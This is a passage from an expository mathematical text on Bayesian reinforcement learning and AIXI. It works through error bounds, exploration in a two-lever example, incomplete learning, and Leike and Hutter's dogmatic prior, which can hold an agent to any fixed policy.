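Because the theorem requires only merging, it applies to several predictors that don't average over all their candidates. One is the minimum-description-length forecaster, which relies on a single candidate at each step. Its predictions also merge strongly, so its estimate of the value of the agent's policy converges without any condition on the horizon. Hutter had already proved this in 2009 for a fixed policy under geometric discounting. He also pointed out that planning in the chosen candidate is tractable if every candidate is a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. A mixture of such environments, he wrote,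 is a "nightmare to deal with".

A second alternative derives probabilities from data compression. It gives a sequence of percepts probability 2^−Km, where Km is the length of the shortest program that prints those percepts when it receives the agent's actions as input. Like a mixture, this predictor dominates every computable environment, so it also merges strongly.

Neither the compression predictor nor AIXI's mixture is computable. The speed prior is a computable alternative that divides each program's weight by its running time. Leike shows that this prior merges almost weakly with every environment whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor.

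| Predictor | True environments covered | Merging | Bounded horizon needed? | What goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | All in a countable class | Strong | No | The gap |
| Minimum description length | All in a countable class | Strong | No | The gap |
| Universal compression | All computable ones | Strong | No | The gap |
| Speed prior | All that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate | Almost weak | Yes | The average gap |

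### The error budget

Convergence alone doesn't tell us how many mistakes an agent will make on the way. For the Bayesian mixture, the prior weight of the true environment gives a limit. The policy cancels in the ratio of the two history distributions, and so

μ^π(h) / ξ^π(h) = μ(h) / ξ(h) ≤ 1/w(μ)

for every history h. As with the coin, the expected logarithm of this ratio under μ^π is the total of the expected one-step divergences. Write dₜ for the divergence at step t, also called relative entropy, given the history before it. Then

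E[d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …] ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The right-hand side limits the total expected relative entropy over the agent's whole life. Under a prior like AIXI's, an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the limit is 100 · ln 2, or 69.3 nats (the unit of relative entropy for natural logarithms). Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two predictions is at most the square root of half their relative entropy. A step whose error, measured by this distance, is above 0.1 therefore adds more than 0.02 nats. Dividing 69.3 by 0.02 gives an expected number of such steps of at most about 3,470, however long the agent runs. For errors above 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher, about 347,000 steps. Ten more bits of program length raise either limit by only a tenth.

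Values depend on more than one step. The relative entropy of a prediction for the next H steps is the expected sum of the H one-step terms. When we add these relative entropies over all times, each step counts at most H times, so the bound on the total grows by a factor of H. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the next 44 steps carry all but 1 per cent of the weight on future rewards. The expected number of steps at which the agent's estimate of its own value is off by more than 0.11 is then at most 44 × 3,466, or about 152,500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps and the limit is about 1.6 million.

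For a bounded horizon, the squared distances have a finite expected total, so the distances go to zero almost surely. This proves convergence without the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. That theorem is needed when the horizon is unbounded, where there is no such bound on the total. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls it good news for AIXI that convergence holds even there, but warns that it can be slow. He expects reasonable speed if the horizon grows slowly, and leaves the proof as an open problem.

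The budget also doesn't determine when the errors occur. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's universal predictor does poorly at steps whose number is simple to describe. An environment that behaves normally until step 1,048,576 and then changes has a short program, because that number is 2 to the power 20. It therefore starts with a fairly large weight, and no evidence before that step can count against it. A change at a typical seven-digit step takes a longer program, so the predictor gives it less weight.

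Choosing a single candidate instead of averaging gives a much larger bound on total error. In Hutter's comparison, the bound for minimum description length can be a multiple of 2^K, where K is the code length of the true environment in bits, while the bound for the mixture is a multiple of K. If K is 100, 2^K has 31 digits, while the mixture's bound is 69.3. The reason is easiest to see in deterministic environments. If the true hypothesis is number 1,000 on a list ordered from simplest to most complex, a predictor that always uses the simplest surviving hypothesis may have to discard the 999 before it one by one, making a mistake each time. If hypothesis number i has a weight proportional to 1/i², a weighted-majority predictor makes at most about 20 mistakes.

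### Where untried actions drop out

The mixture and the true environment are combined with the same policy, so they agree exactly on how likely the agent is to take each action. All the disagreement at a step is about the percept that follows. The relative entropy of the step is therefore an average over actions a, weighted by the policy:

dₜ = Σ π(a | hₜ) · (relative entropy between μ(· | hₜa) and ξ(· | hₜa))

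On the commuter's first morning, with ν₁ true and equal weights on the two candidates, the relative entropy is 0.072 nats for the bridge and 0.092 for the tunnel. A commuter who takes the bridge with probability 0.7 uses 0.7 × 0.072 + 0.3 × 0.092 = 0.078 nats of the budget. One who always takes the bridge uses 0.072, however bad the prediction for the tunnel is, because the tunnel's term is multiplied by zero.

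Even a small probability of trying an action limits the agent's errors about it. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01 at every step, an error above 0.1 about that action can use up as little as 0.0002 nats per step. Such an error can last for about 347,000 steps before it exhausts the budget of 69.3 nats. But the agent tries the action only once in 100 steps on average, so the expected number of tries with an error that large is at most 3,470. If the probability is zero, the agent never tries the action, and the inequality holds whatever the agent believes about it.

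For the same reason, the theorem needs less than a full grain of truth. The proof uses the true environment μ only through the history distribution μ^π. If some candidate gives the same percept probabilities as μ after every history that π can produce, its history distribution under π is also μ^π. As long as that candidate has positive prior weight, convergence follows even if μ is missing from the class. For example, a commuter with one candidate that is right about the bridge still learns the value of taking the bridge every day, even if every candidate is wrong about the tunnel.

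For every policy π′, the theorem guarantees that the estimate V_ξ^π′ converges to V_μ^π′ along the histories that π′ produces. An agent that follows a different policy π sees the histories of π instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate for π′ converges along those, so the agent doesn't necessarily learn the value of π′.

The agent may still learn about π′ if its candidate environments link the outcomes of different actions. After 20 mornings on the bridge with 18 punctual arrivals, the commuter's estimate for the tunnel has dropped from 0.4 to 0.204, close to the true 0.2, without any trips through it. This happens because only one environment in the class has a good bridge, and that environment also has the correct value for the tunnel. Adding a third candidate with the same bridge and a different tunnel would prevent this, since no number of bridge crossings could distinguish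 the two.

### How far the agent can remain from the best policy

A correct estimate of one's own value is compatible with a poor policy. Suppose that π′ is better than π in the true environment but worse in the mixture:

V_μ^π′ > V_μ^π, but V_ξ^π′ < V_ξ^π

A Bayesian agent has no reason to follow π′ as long as the second inequality holds. If it follows π, its estimate of V_μ^π becomes arbitrarily accurate, but both inequalities can remain true forever. Hutter calls his value theorem for minimum description length "weaker than it may appear" for a related reason. Following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because such a policy doesn't explore properly.

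As Leike (2016) notes in *Exploration Potential*, on-policy value convergence does not imply that the agent's model converges to the truth, and the agent may never learn the value of the policy that is best in μ.

That paper introduces a measure of what is still missing. For each candidate ν, take the policy that is best in ν and compare its value in ν with the agent's present estimate of the value of that policy. Exploration potential, EP, is the average size of this difference over all candidates, weighted by their posterior weights. For an agent that follows the best policy π in its mixture,

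V_μ^*(h) − V_μ^π(h) ≤ [V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h)] + EP(h) / w(μ | h)

where V_μ^* is the highest value that any policy has in μ. On-policy convergence makes the bracket vanish, and the posterior weight w(μ | h) has a limit above zero almost surely. Whether the agent ends up acting optimally then depends on the exploration potential. If it goes to zero, the shortfall does too. For the commuter with two candidates, taking the bridge is optimal in both, and after the 20 mornings in the table EP/w is already down to about 0.006. The exploration potential can stay large if a candidate that keeps its weight has a best policy involving an action that the agent never takes.

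Leike proves that the converse also holds if each environment in the class has a best policy that no very different policy can match in the long run. Under that condition, a policy that comes to act optimally in every environment of the class must drive the exploration potential to zero. A policy can act optimally in just one environment without doing this. Leike simulated a choice between four slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. A policy that always pulls the first arm is optimal and can learn that arm's value to any precision. Its exploration potential fell only slightly, because it never collects evidence about the other three arms and would have the same record if one of them paid out with probability 0.9.

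## A known lever and an untried lever

An agent pulls one of two levers, A or B, at each step. Lever A always pays 0.5. The agent considers two candidate environments, which differ only in what lever B pays. B always pays 1 in the good-B environment, which has prior weight p, and always pays 0 in the bad-B environment. The agent discounts geometrically with factor γ and follows the policy with the highest value under its mixture of the two environments.

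This is the commuter's problem without chance. Since B always pays the same amount, the agent would learn which environment is true by pulling B once.

### A ratio that never changes

Suppose two environments ν and ρ satisfy ν(h) = ρ(h) for every history h that a policy π can produce. Then, for an agent following π, the ratio of their posterior weights always equals the ratio of their prior weights.

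The proof takes one line. Bayes' rule gives w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), and the same for ρ. When we divide one by the other, ξ(h) cancels:

w(ν | h) / w(ρ | h) = [w(ν) / w(ρ)] · [ν(h) / ρ(h)] = w(ν) / w(ρ)

The argument doesn't depend on which environment is true, how long the history is or how many other candidates the agent considers. Other candidates can raise or lower the two weights, but only by the same factor. If ν and ρ start at 0.1 and 0.3, and the history rules out a third candidate that had the remaining 0.6, the weights rise to 0.25 and 0.75.

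Conversely, the same equation implies that if the ratio never changes on any history that π can produce, then ν(h) = ρ(h) on all those histories. An agent can therefore tell two environments apart only if they differ on some history that its policy can produce.

An agent that always pulls A can see only one history, in which A pays 0.5 every time. Both environments give that history probability 1, so the weight on good B stays at p. The mixture also predicts A's payoff with certainty, so the agent never makes a prediction error that could correct its belief about B.

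The error budget caps the total relative entropy between the agent's predictions and the truth. If p is 0.05 and B is in fact good, the budget is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The agent that stays with A uses none of it, and so learns nothing about B. One pull of B would use all of it, because the mixture gives B's actual payoff a probability of only 0.05.

### When the agent pulls B

Suppose first that a bad B does no lasting harm, so the agent can return to A after one disappointing pull. Staying with A has value 0.5. Pulling B has value 1 if B is good. If B is bad, the agent gets 0 now and 0.5 on every later step, which has value γ/2. The agent therefore pulls B if

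p + (1 − p) · γ/2 > 1/2

which rearranges to

p > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. In terms of odds, the condition is p/(1 − p) > 1 − γ. A bad pull loses 0.5 once, whereas a good B gains 0.5 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) times as much as a single gain of 0.5.

Delay doesn't help. Pulls of A reveal nothing about B, so the agent faces the same calculation at every step, and waiting only discounts any gain. The agent pulls B on the first step or never. (This holds for geometric discounting. If the effective horizon grows, the threshold falls over time.)

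A myopic agent, which cares only about the next payoff, has γ = 0 and tries the untried lever only if p > 0.5. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that the probability that myopic Bayesian agents never choose a given lever is at least the amount by which they initially expect the other lever to pay more. With p = 0.05, that bound is 0.45. The probability is averaged over the prior, so it includes worlds in which the neglected lever is worse.

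### Trials that cannot be undone

Suppose that a bad B is a trap, and that after one pull both levers pay 0 forever. Pulling B then has value p, so the agent does it only if p > 0.5, whatever its discount factor. A more patient agent gives more weight to both the permanent gain from a good B and the permanent loss from a bad one, and the weight on each grows by the same factor.

Between these extremes, a bad B might cost the agent m steps without reward before it can return to A. The same calculation gives the threshold (1 − γᵐ) / (2 − γᵐ):

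| Steps lost if B is bad | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.394 | 0.087 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 0.087 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 44 steps, ignoring the last 1 per cent of the reward, so a loss of 100 steps is practically a trap for it. The same loss is a moderate setback for an agent with γ = 0.999.

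Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent can behave as badly as possible until step t, switch to the best policy, and from then on do nearly as well as an agent that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference going to zero as t grows. The harmless version of bad B is recoverable because the best policy is worth 0.5 after any history. The trap is not, because pulling B reduces the value of the best policy from 0.5 to 0.

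When an environment may contain traps, no policy can guarantee good results. Leike describes two environments in which the agent's first action fixes its reward for ever. In one, action A leads to reward 0 at every step and action B to reward 1, and in the other the actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, in one of the two environments it gets 1 less reward per step than it could have.

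Even without traps, a Bayesian agent may never learn what B does. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, it never pulls B even if a bad B is harmless. At that p, trying B is worthwhile only if γ is above 18/19, or about 0.947.

### Ten thousand steps with the wrong lever

Suppose p is 0.05, γ is 0.9 and B is actually good. The agent pulls A at every step, whether it thinks a bad B would be harmless or a trap.

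| Steps | Weight on good B | Error about the payoff of A | Error about the payoff of B | Reward lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 5,000 |

Pulling B would give a reward of 1, but the agent expects 0.05, so its error about B is 0.95. If a bad B is harmless, the exploration potential, which measures how much the agent still has to learn about the candidates' best policies, also stays constant, at p(1 − p), or 0.0475.

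Posterior weights are martingales, so they converge with probability one, but they need not converge to the truth. The coin forecaster's weight on the true bias goes to 1 because every toss provides evidence, whereas the lever agent's weight on the true environment converges to its starting value of 0.05.

Given its beliefs, the agent is right to stay with A, because trying a harmless B has an expected value of 0.4775, less than the 0.5 from A. If we ran 100 such agents in worlds drawn from the prior, about five would gain 0.5 from trying B and the other 95 would each lose 0.05, for a total gain of about 2.5 and a total loss of about 4.75. AIXI is optimal in the same sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

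### Giving up on a lever after trying it

A single pull of B shows whether it is good, but only because the payoffs are deterministic. Suppose instead that B pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and otherwise pays 0. Then each success multiplies the odds that B is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4.

With γ = 0.9, the best rule is to keep pulling B while p is above about 0.16. At that threshold the expected gain and loss balance, because a good B would gain 0.3 per pull over a discounted total of 7.87 pulls, and a bad one would lose 0.3 per pull over 1.50. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 therefore pulls B first. If failures outnumber successes by two, p falls to 1/17, or 0.059, and the agent returns to A permanently. If B is good, this happens one time in 16. The agent's p then stays at 0.059, and it expects an average reward of 0.235 per pull from B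 when the true average is 0.8.

Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces it to Rothschild, who proved in 1974 that it can happen to an optimal player with two levers, random payoffs of 0 or 1 and discounted rewards. Others later extended the result to more levers and other payoff distributions. The result depends on discounting, since Kelly showed in 1981 that learning is complete without it. This agrees with the formula for the harmless lever, whose threshold goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

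*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) studies a safe lever and a risky one in continuous time. If the evidence per unit of time stays within fixed limits, the agent never becomes certain in finite time, and it learns the truth in the limit if and only if it uses the risky lever for an infinite amount of time.

Orseau proved that no prior can keep the agent trying B in every computable environment, and Leike's version of the proof resembles the lever example. In an environment μ, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other starts a detour that gives no reward for so long that, if the agent begins it at step t, the agent's value from then on is at most 1/t.

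Suppose the agent took the detour infinitely often. At those moments the true value of its policy would approach zero, and by on-policy value convergence its estimate of that value would too. But μ is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ), and the best policy for μ is worth 0.5. The agent's estimate of what it can get is therefore never below w(μ)/2. This contradicts the estimate approaching zero, so the agent takes the detour only finitely often.

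So the agent must stop taking the detour after some step t₀. Another environment is identical to μ until t₀, after which the action the agent has given up leads to a reward of 1 forever. In this second environment, the agent never finds out, and its value stays 0.5 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

### Evidence about B from pulling A

The weights in the two-lever example can't change because the candidates assign the same probabilities to everything that happens at A. A different prior can link B to something the agent sees when it pulls A.

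Suppose a lamp next to lever A lights up on 60 per cent of pulls in the good-B environment and on 40 per cent in the bad-B environment. A still yields 0.5 in both. Each lit pull multiplies the odds on good B by 1.5, and each dark pull divides them by 1.5. The agent starts at p = 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. If B is good, the lead of lit pulls over dark ones grows by an average of one every five pulls. A lead of eight, which takes an average of 40 pulls, brings p to 0.57.

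By then the agent has certainly tried a harmless B, because when p is above 0.5 it expects B to pay more than A on the next pull alone. It first tries B at some p between 1/11 and 0.5, since it now has a reason to wait for more evidence from the lamp. If a bad B is a trap, waiting is more valuable, but the agent will still pull B by the time p exceeds 10/11. It reaches that level with a lead of 13, after an average of 65 pulls. The lamp is the agent's only risk-free evidence about a possible trap.

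Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when evidence from one lever is enough. Their greedy learner starts with the results of one or more pulls it did not choose. At each later step, it finds the candidate that best fits the record and pulls that candidate's best lever. They define a decoy as a false candidate whose best lever is not truly the best but pays what that candidate predicts. The bad-B environment is a decoy for the good-B environment, because its best lever is A, which pays 0.5 in both. There is no decoy if B is truly bad.

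They prove that, for a finite set of candidates, the greedy learner's total loss grows at most logarithmically with time if no decoy exists. If one does, then after pulling each lever once, the learner has a positive, possibly very small, probability of pulling the decoy's lever forever. One of their examples without decoys has two levers whose average payoffs add up to a known number. If the sum is 1.5, a learner that finds A pays 0.5 on average also knows that B pays 1.

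Weaker links between levers often fail to teach the agent about a lever it hasn't tried. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost every problem in which a lever's payoff is a linear function of its known features, and for almost every problem in which similar levers must have similar payoffs.

The earlier positive result doesn't carry over to a Bayes-optimal agent. In an example adapted from Leike, a known lever gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other levers gives 1 while the rest give 0. The agent is certain that the known lever isn't the best, so there is no decoy, and a greedy learner will eventually find the right one. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finding it adds only 0.1 to the total discounted reward, and each failed pull gives up 0.99, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known lever forever. Over the first 1,000 steps, it loses 10 compared with always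 pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling, which picks a candidate at random from its posterior and follows that candidate's best policy for a while, tries about 500 levers on average and loses about 500.

### Links that come from simplicity

AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A single program has to produce the payoffs of both levers, and it can be shorter if it uses the same rule for both. The prior therefore creates some links between the payoffs without anyone adding them by hand.

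Suppose levers A and B each repeat a pattern of 20 payoffs of 0 or 1. Under a prior that treats the levers as independent, learning A's pattern doesn't change the agent's beliefs about B, and the chance that B has the same pattern is about one in a million. Now suppose the prior instead halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program needs 5 extra bits to make B copy A, or 25 to give B its own pattern, since the pattern takes 20. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, so the programs that give B its own pattern together weigh as much as the single program in which B copies A. An agent that has learned A's pattern then gives a probability of about one half to B having the same one. If A's pattern begins with a 1, the agent's probability that B's does too rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

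Once the record has fixed the rule for A, the agent's belief about B depends on how many more bits each candidate needs to describe B. In the original example, "B always pays 1" and "B always pays 0" are both short rules. If the good-B program is four bits longer, and these are the only two candidates left, the odds on good B are 1 to 16, so p is about 0.059, below the threshold of 1/11. On a machine where the programs have equal lengths, p is 0.5 and an agent with γ = 0.9 tries a harmless B at once.

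The choice of machine matters much less for the agent's predictions about actions it takes than for its predictions about an untried lever. Four more bits in the program for the true environment add only 4 · ln 2, or 2.8 nats, to the bound on the agent's total prediction error, and experience corrects its errors within that bound. The agent gets no experience that could correct a four-bit handicap for a lever it never tries.

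Evidence from A also can't make a link between A and B certain. For every environment in AIXI's class, there is another that differs only in that B gives no reward. If it takes 20 bits to state this exception, the variant starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. By the lemma, that ratio stays the same for as long as the agent pulls only A. The agent may be very confident that B follows the same simple rule as A, and it may well be right. But this confidence comes from the lengths of programs on a particular machine. On a machine where the exception is shorter to state than the rule, the same record from A would leave the agent just as confident that B gives no reward.

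## A prior that punishes every departure from a fixed policy

The agent with two levers stayed with lever A because its prior gave lever B too little chance of being good. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable prior can hold AIXI to any computable policy, however bad, as long as the policy keeps earning some minimum reward. The prior makes the agent believe that departing from the policy will probably lead to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary doctrine.

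### Building the prior

Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν from AIXI's mixture ξ and any deterministic policy π that a program can compute, such as "always pull lever A" or "do nothing". As long as the agent's actions agree with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. From the first action that departs from π, ν returns a reward of 0 and a blank observation at every step.

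A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approximate ξ from below and can compute π to check each action. So ν already belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and the usual prior gives it some small weight. The dogmatic prior raises that weight to at least one half. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment keeps ε/2 times its old weight, and ν gets an extra weight of 1/2. Since no weight is zero, ξ′ is again a universal mixture, and an agent that maximises value in ξ′ is an AIXI agent in the same sense as the original. The prior weights add up to less than one, which the theory permits.

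By the theorem, for every history h that agrees with π, if the value of π under ξ after h is above ε, then the action π prescribes after h is the only optimal action under ξ′.

### The proof with ε = 0.1

With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has 0.05. While the agent follows π, both give every percept the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at 10 to 1. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights stay at 1/1.1, or about 0.909, for ν and 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, for ξ.

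If the agent departs from π, ν pays nothing from then on, and ξ can contribute a value of at most 1. Departing is therefore worth at most

0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091

ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent keeps to π, so π has the same value in both. Its value in ξ′ is therefore its value in ξ, which is above 0.1 by assumption. Since 0.1 is more than 0.091, keeping to π is better than any departure. The proof works for every ε, because departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

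A single departure would usually refute ν. Under ν, the percept after a departure is certain to be blank with a reward of 0, so any other percept would reduce ν's weight to zero and leave the agent with its original mixture ξ. The agent gives ν a probability of 0.909 and could test it in one step, but it expects to lose too much reward by doing so.

The agent can abandon π only if the value it expects from following π falls to ε or below. Even then it may stay, depending on how much the alternatives are worth in ξ. If the best alternative is worth 0.8 in ξ, it is worth only 0.073 in ξ′, so the agent follows π until it expects less than 0.073 from doing so. A smaller ε makes leaving harder. With ε = 0.001, every departure is worth less than 0.001.

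### What the agent learns while it conforms

Leike and Hutter's construction requires the class of environments to contain ξ itself. In his thesis, Leike adapts it to classes that don't contain their own mixture by adding a modified copy of each environment. The copy behaves like the original as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The prior assigns a fraction ε of each original weight to the environment and 1 − ε to its copy.

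This version applies to the commuter from the first section. In ν₁ the bridge is on time 90 per cent of the time and the tunnel 20 per cent, and in ν₂ both are on time 60 per cent of the time, so the bridge is at least as good as the tunnel in both. Let π be "take the tunnel every morning" and ε be 0.1. Each candidate then has a twin with nine times its weight, in which the first trip across the bridge makes the commuter late that day and every day afterwards, by either road.

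Suppose that ν₁ is true, and that the commuter starts with equal weight on the two pairs.

| Mornings in the tunnel | On time | Estimated value of the tunnel (true value 0.2) | Estimated value of switching to the bridge (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

After 20 mornings the commuter's estimate for the tunnel is almost exactly right. The commuter is also nearly certain that the truth is either ν₁ or its twin, and therefore that the bridge would be on time 90 per cent of the time if the threat were empty. But tunnel trips can't distinguish ν₁ from its twin, so the estimate for the bridge includes only a tenth of that 0.9. No record of tunnel trips can change the decision, because the estimate for the tunnel never falls below 0.2 and the estimate for the bridge never rises above 0.09.

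Learning has the same effect on AIXI with the dogmatic prior. On-policy value convergence means that ξ's estimate of π's value approaches the true value along the histories that π produces. If the true value stays above ε by some margin, the estimate eventually does too. From then on the theorem applies at every step, and the agent keeps following π because it has learned π's value accurately. If π yields less reward than the prior suggested, the agent learns this too, and may then stop following π.

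Before the estimate has settled, a run of bad luck might push it below ε. Leike and Hutter avoid this by choosing ε after fixing the number of steps to cover. There are only finitely many histories of a given length, and ξ gives π a value above zero after each of them, so some ε lies below all of these values. Discounting makes the remaining steps unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, if a prior holds the agent to π for the 459 steps of its effective horizon, the agent's total value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment. If only a fixed number of steps count toward the agent's value, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones.

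An agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and let π be a policy that is right on every third bit and wrong on the others. With a dogmatic prior for π, the agent gets an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random would get 1/2.

Leike and Hutter note one exception, an agent that cares only about the next reward, which they call too "hedonistic" to be deterred by the threat of hell. The escape condition explains why. For such an agent, the value of following π is the chance that π's next prediction is right. As the agent learns the pattern, this chance falls towards zero on two steps out of three. On one of those steps the agent eventually tries the other bit, which refutes ν if it earns a reward.

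### A cost of three nats

The dogmatic prior does little harm to the agent's predictions. With ε = 0.1, each environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight, so the bound on the total relative entropy between predictions and truth grows by at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. For an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long, that bound rises from 69.3 to 72.3 nats, and the bound on the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 rises from about 3,470 to about 3,620. While the agent follows π, its predictions don't get worse at all, because ξ and ξ′ make identical predictions.

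The effect on behaviour has no such limit. The commuter's prior reduces the weights of ν₁ and ν₂ by a factor of 10, which adds 2.3 nats to the budget. With this prior, the commuter loses an average of 0.7 punctual arrivals per morning, or 700 over the first 1,000 mornings and 7,000 over the first 10,000.

In pure prediction, a bad choice of universal machine does limited harm. The universal machine runs the programs whose lengths determine the prior, and any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a compiler of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any sequence by at most a constant, a result called the invariance theorem. The number of errors that Solomonoff's forecaster makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine raises this limit by at most a constant, which is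 negligible over a long enough run.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no such theorem. The agent chooses between two actions by comparing their values, and multiplying some weights by a constant can reverse which value is larger. If the reversal leads the agent to avoid an action, the mistake is as permanent as the untried lever's four-bit handicap, and the agent loses reward at every step.

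Measures of how good an agent is therefore also depend on the machine. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This score is the policy's value in ξ at the start, so the AIXI that uses ξ has the highest possible score by definition. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close as we like to the lowest, because some computable policies come that close and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate one of them.

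One can also keep AIXI unchanged and change the prior in the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. The new prior gives weight 0.999 to an environment where the reward is always 0 if the first action is a and always 1 otherwise. The remaining 0.001 goes to the old mixture. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any chosen margin, some universal prior makes "do nothing" score within that margin of the maximum.

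Another measure, Pareto optimality, does not depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy has it too. For any policy π and any rival, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. The rival does worse than π in an environment that leads to that history and then gives reward 1 forever for π's action and 0 forever for any other. This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action.

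### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic prior by accident. It singles out one policy, π, and places more than 90 per cent of the agent's effective belief in ν, a world that punishes departures from π. A program for the opposite world, which gives a reward of 1 forever after a departure, need not be much longer than the program for ν. If the two worlds equally split the half of the prior that ν now has, each would have a weight of 0.25 out of 0.55, and departing would be worth at least 0.45. The agent would then abandon any policy worth less than that. The dogmatic prior works only because it gives ν much more weight than the opposite world, and Leike and Hutter call the machine behind it unnatural.

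Laurent Orseau had already shown that a less peculiar prior does not remove the problem. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average gap between its value and the best possible value, over all steps so far, goes to zero in every computable environment. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can fall short of optimal behaviour, and he extended the result to infinite horizons and to every static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes at the start and updates only by Bayes' rule. Leike's version of the theorem takes its general form from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

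On-policy learning eventually makes AIXI stop exploring, as explained in the section on the two levers. Suppose the environment μ from that section, with its long unrewarded detour, has a prior weight of 0.01. The agent then always believes it can get at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If it started the detour at step 1,000, its policy would actually be worth at most 0.001, so it would overestimate that value by at least 0.004, and by more at later steps. On-policy value convergence rules out errors this large from some step onwards, so the agent starts the detour only finitely many times.

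The dogmatic prior is built for a chosen policy, and it holds the agent to that policy in every environment where the policy earns enough reward. Orseau's theorem covers every prior, including ordinary ones that would not usually hold an agent to one policy. For each prior, there are environments in which the agent gives up on an action too soon.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment if the discount function is computable. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to go to zero, instead of only its average. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long runs. Another environment is identical until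 then, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" (three steps, if the discount factor is 0.9) unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never finds this out and gets at most 0.5 when it could get at least 0.75.

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets the weak standard under geometric discounting by adding exploration to an agent much like AIXI, although no computable policy can do so. Under a discount function with weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no policy meets the weak standard. AIXI's failure under geometric discounting is therefore avoidable, and it comes from the way a Bayesian agent weighs the reward it expects to lose by exploring.

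Whether an agent should meet the weak standard is a separate question. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no policy can do better inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why not aim for Bayesian optimality instead. The reply was that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The last point follows from the dogmatic prior, so advice to "be Bayesian" gives very little guidance on how to act until someone has also justified a prior.

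Dogmatic priors lose their effect in some smaller classes of environments. One is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent can get back to any state whatever it has done. If the effective horizon also grows without limit, trying everything takes a shrinking share of the time the agent cares about, and Leike credits Hutter with a proof that the Bayesian agent comes to act optimally. If the horizon stays bounded, a bad prior can still keep the agent on a fixed policy, since a delay much longer than the horizon is as bad as a trap.

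### The search for a natural machine

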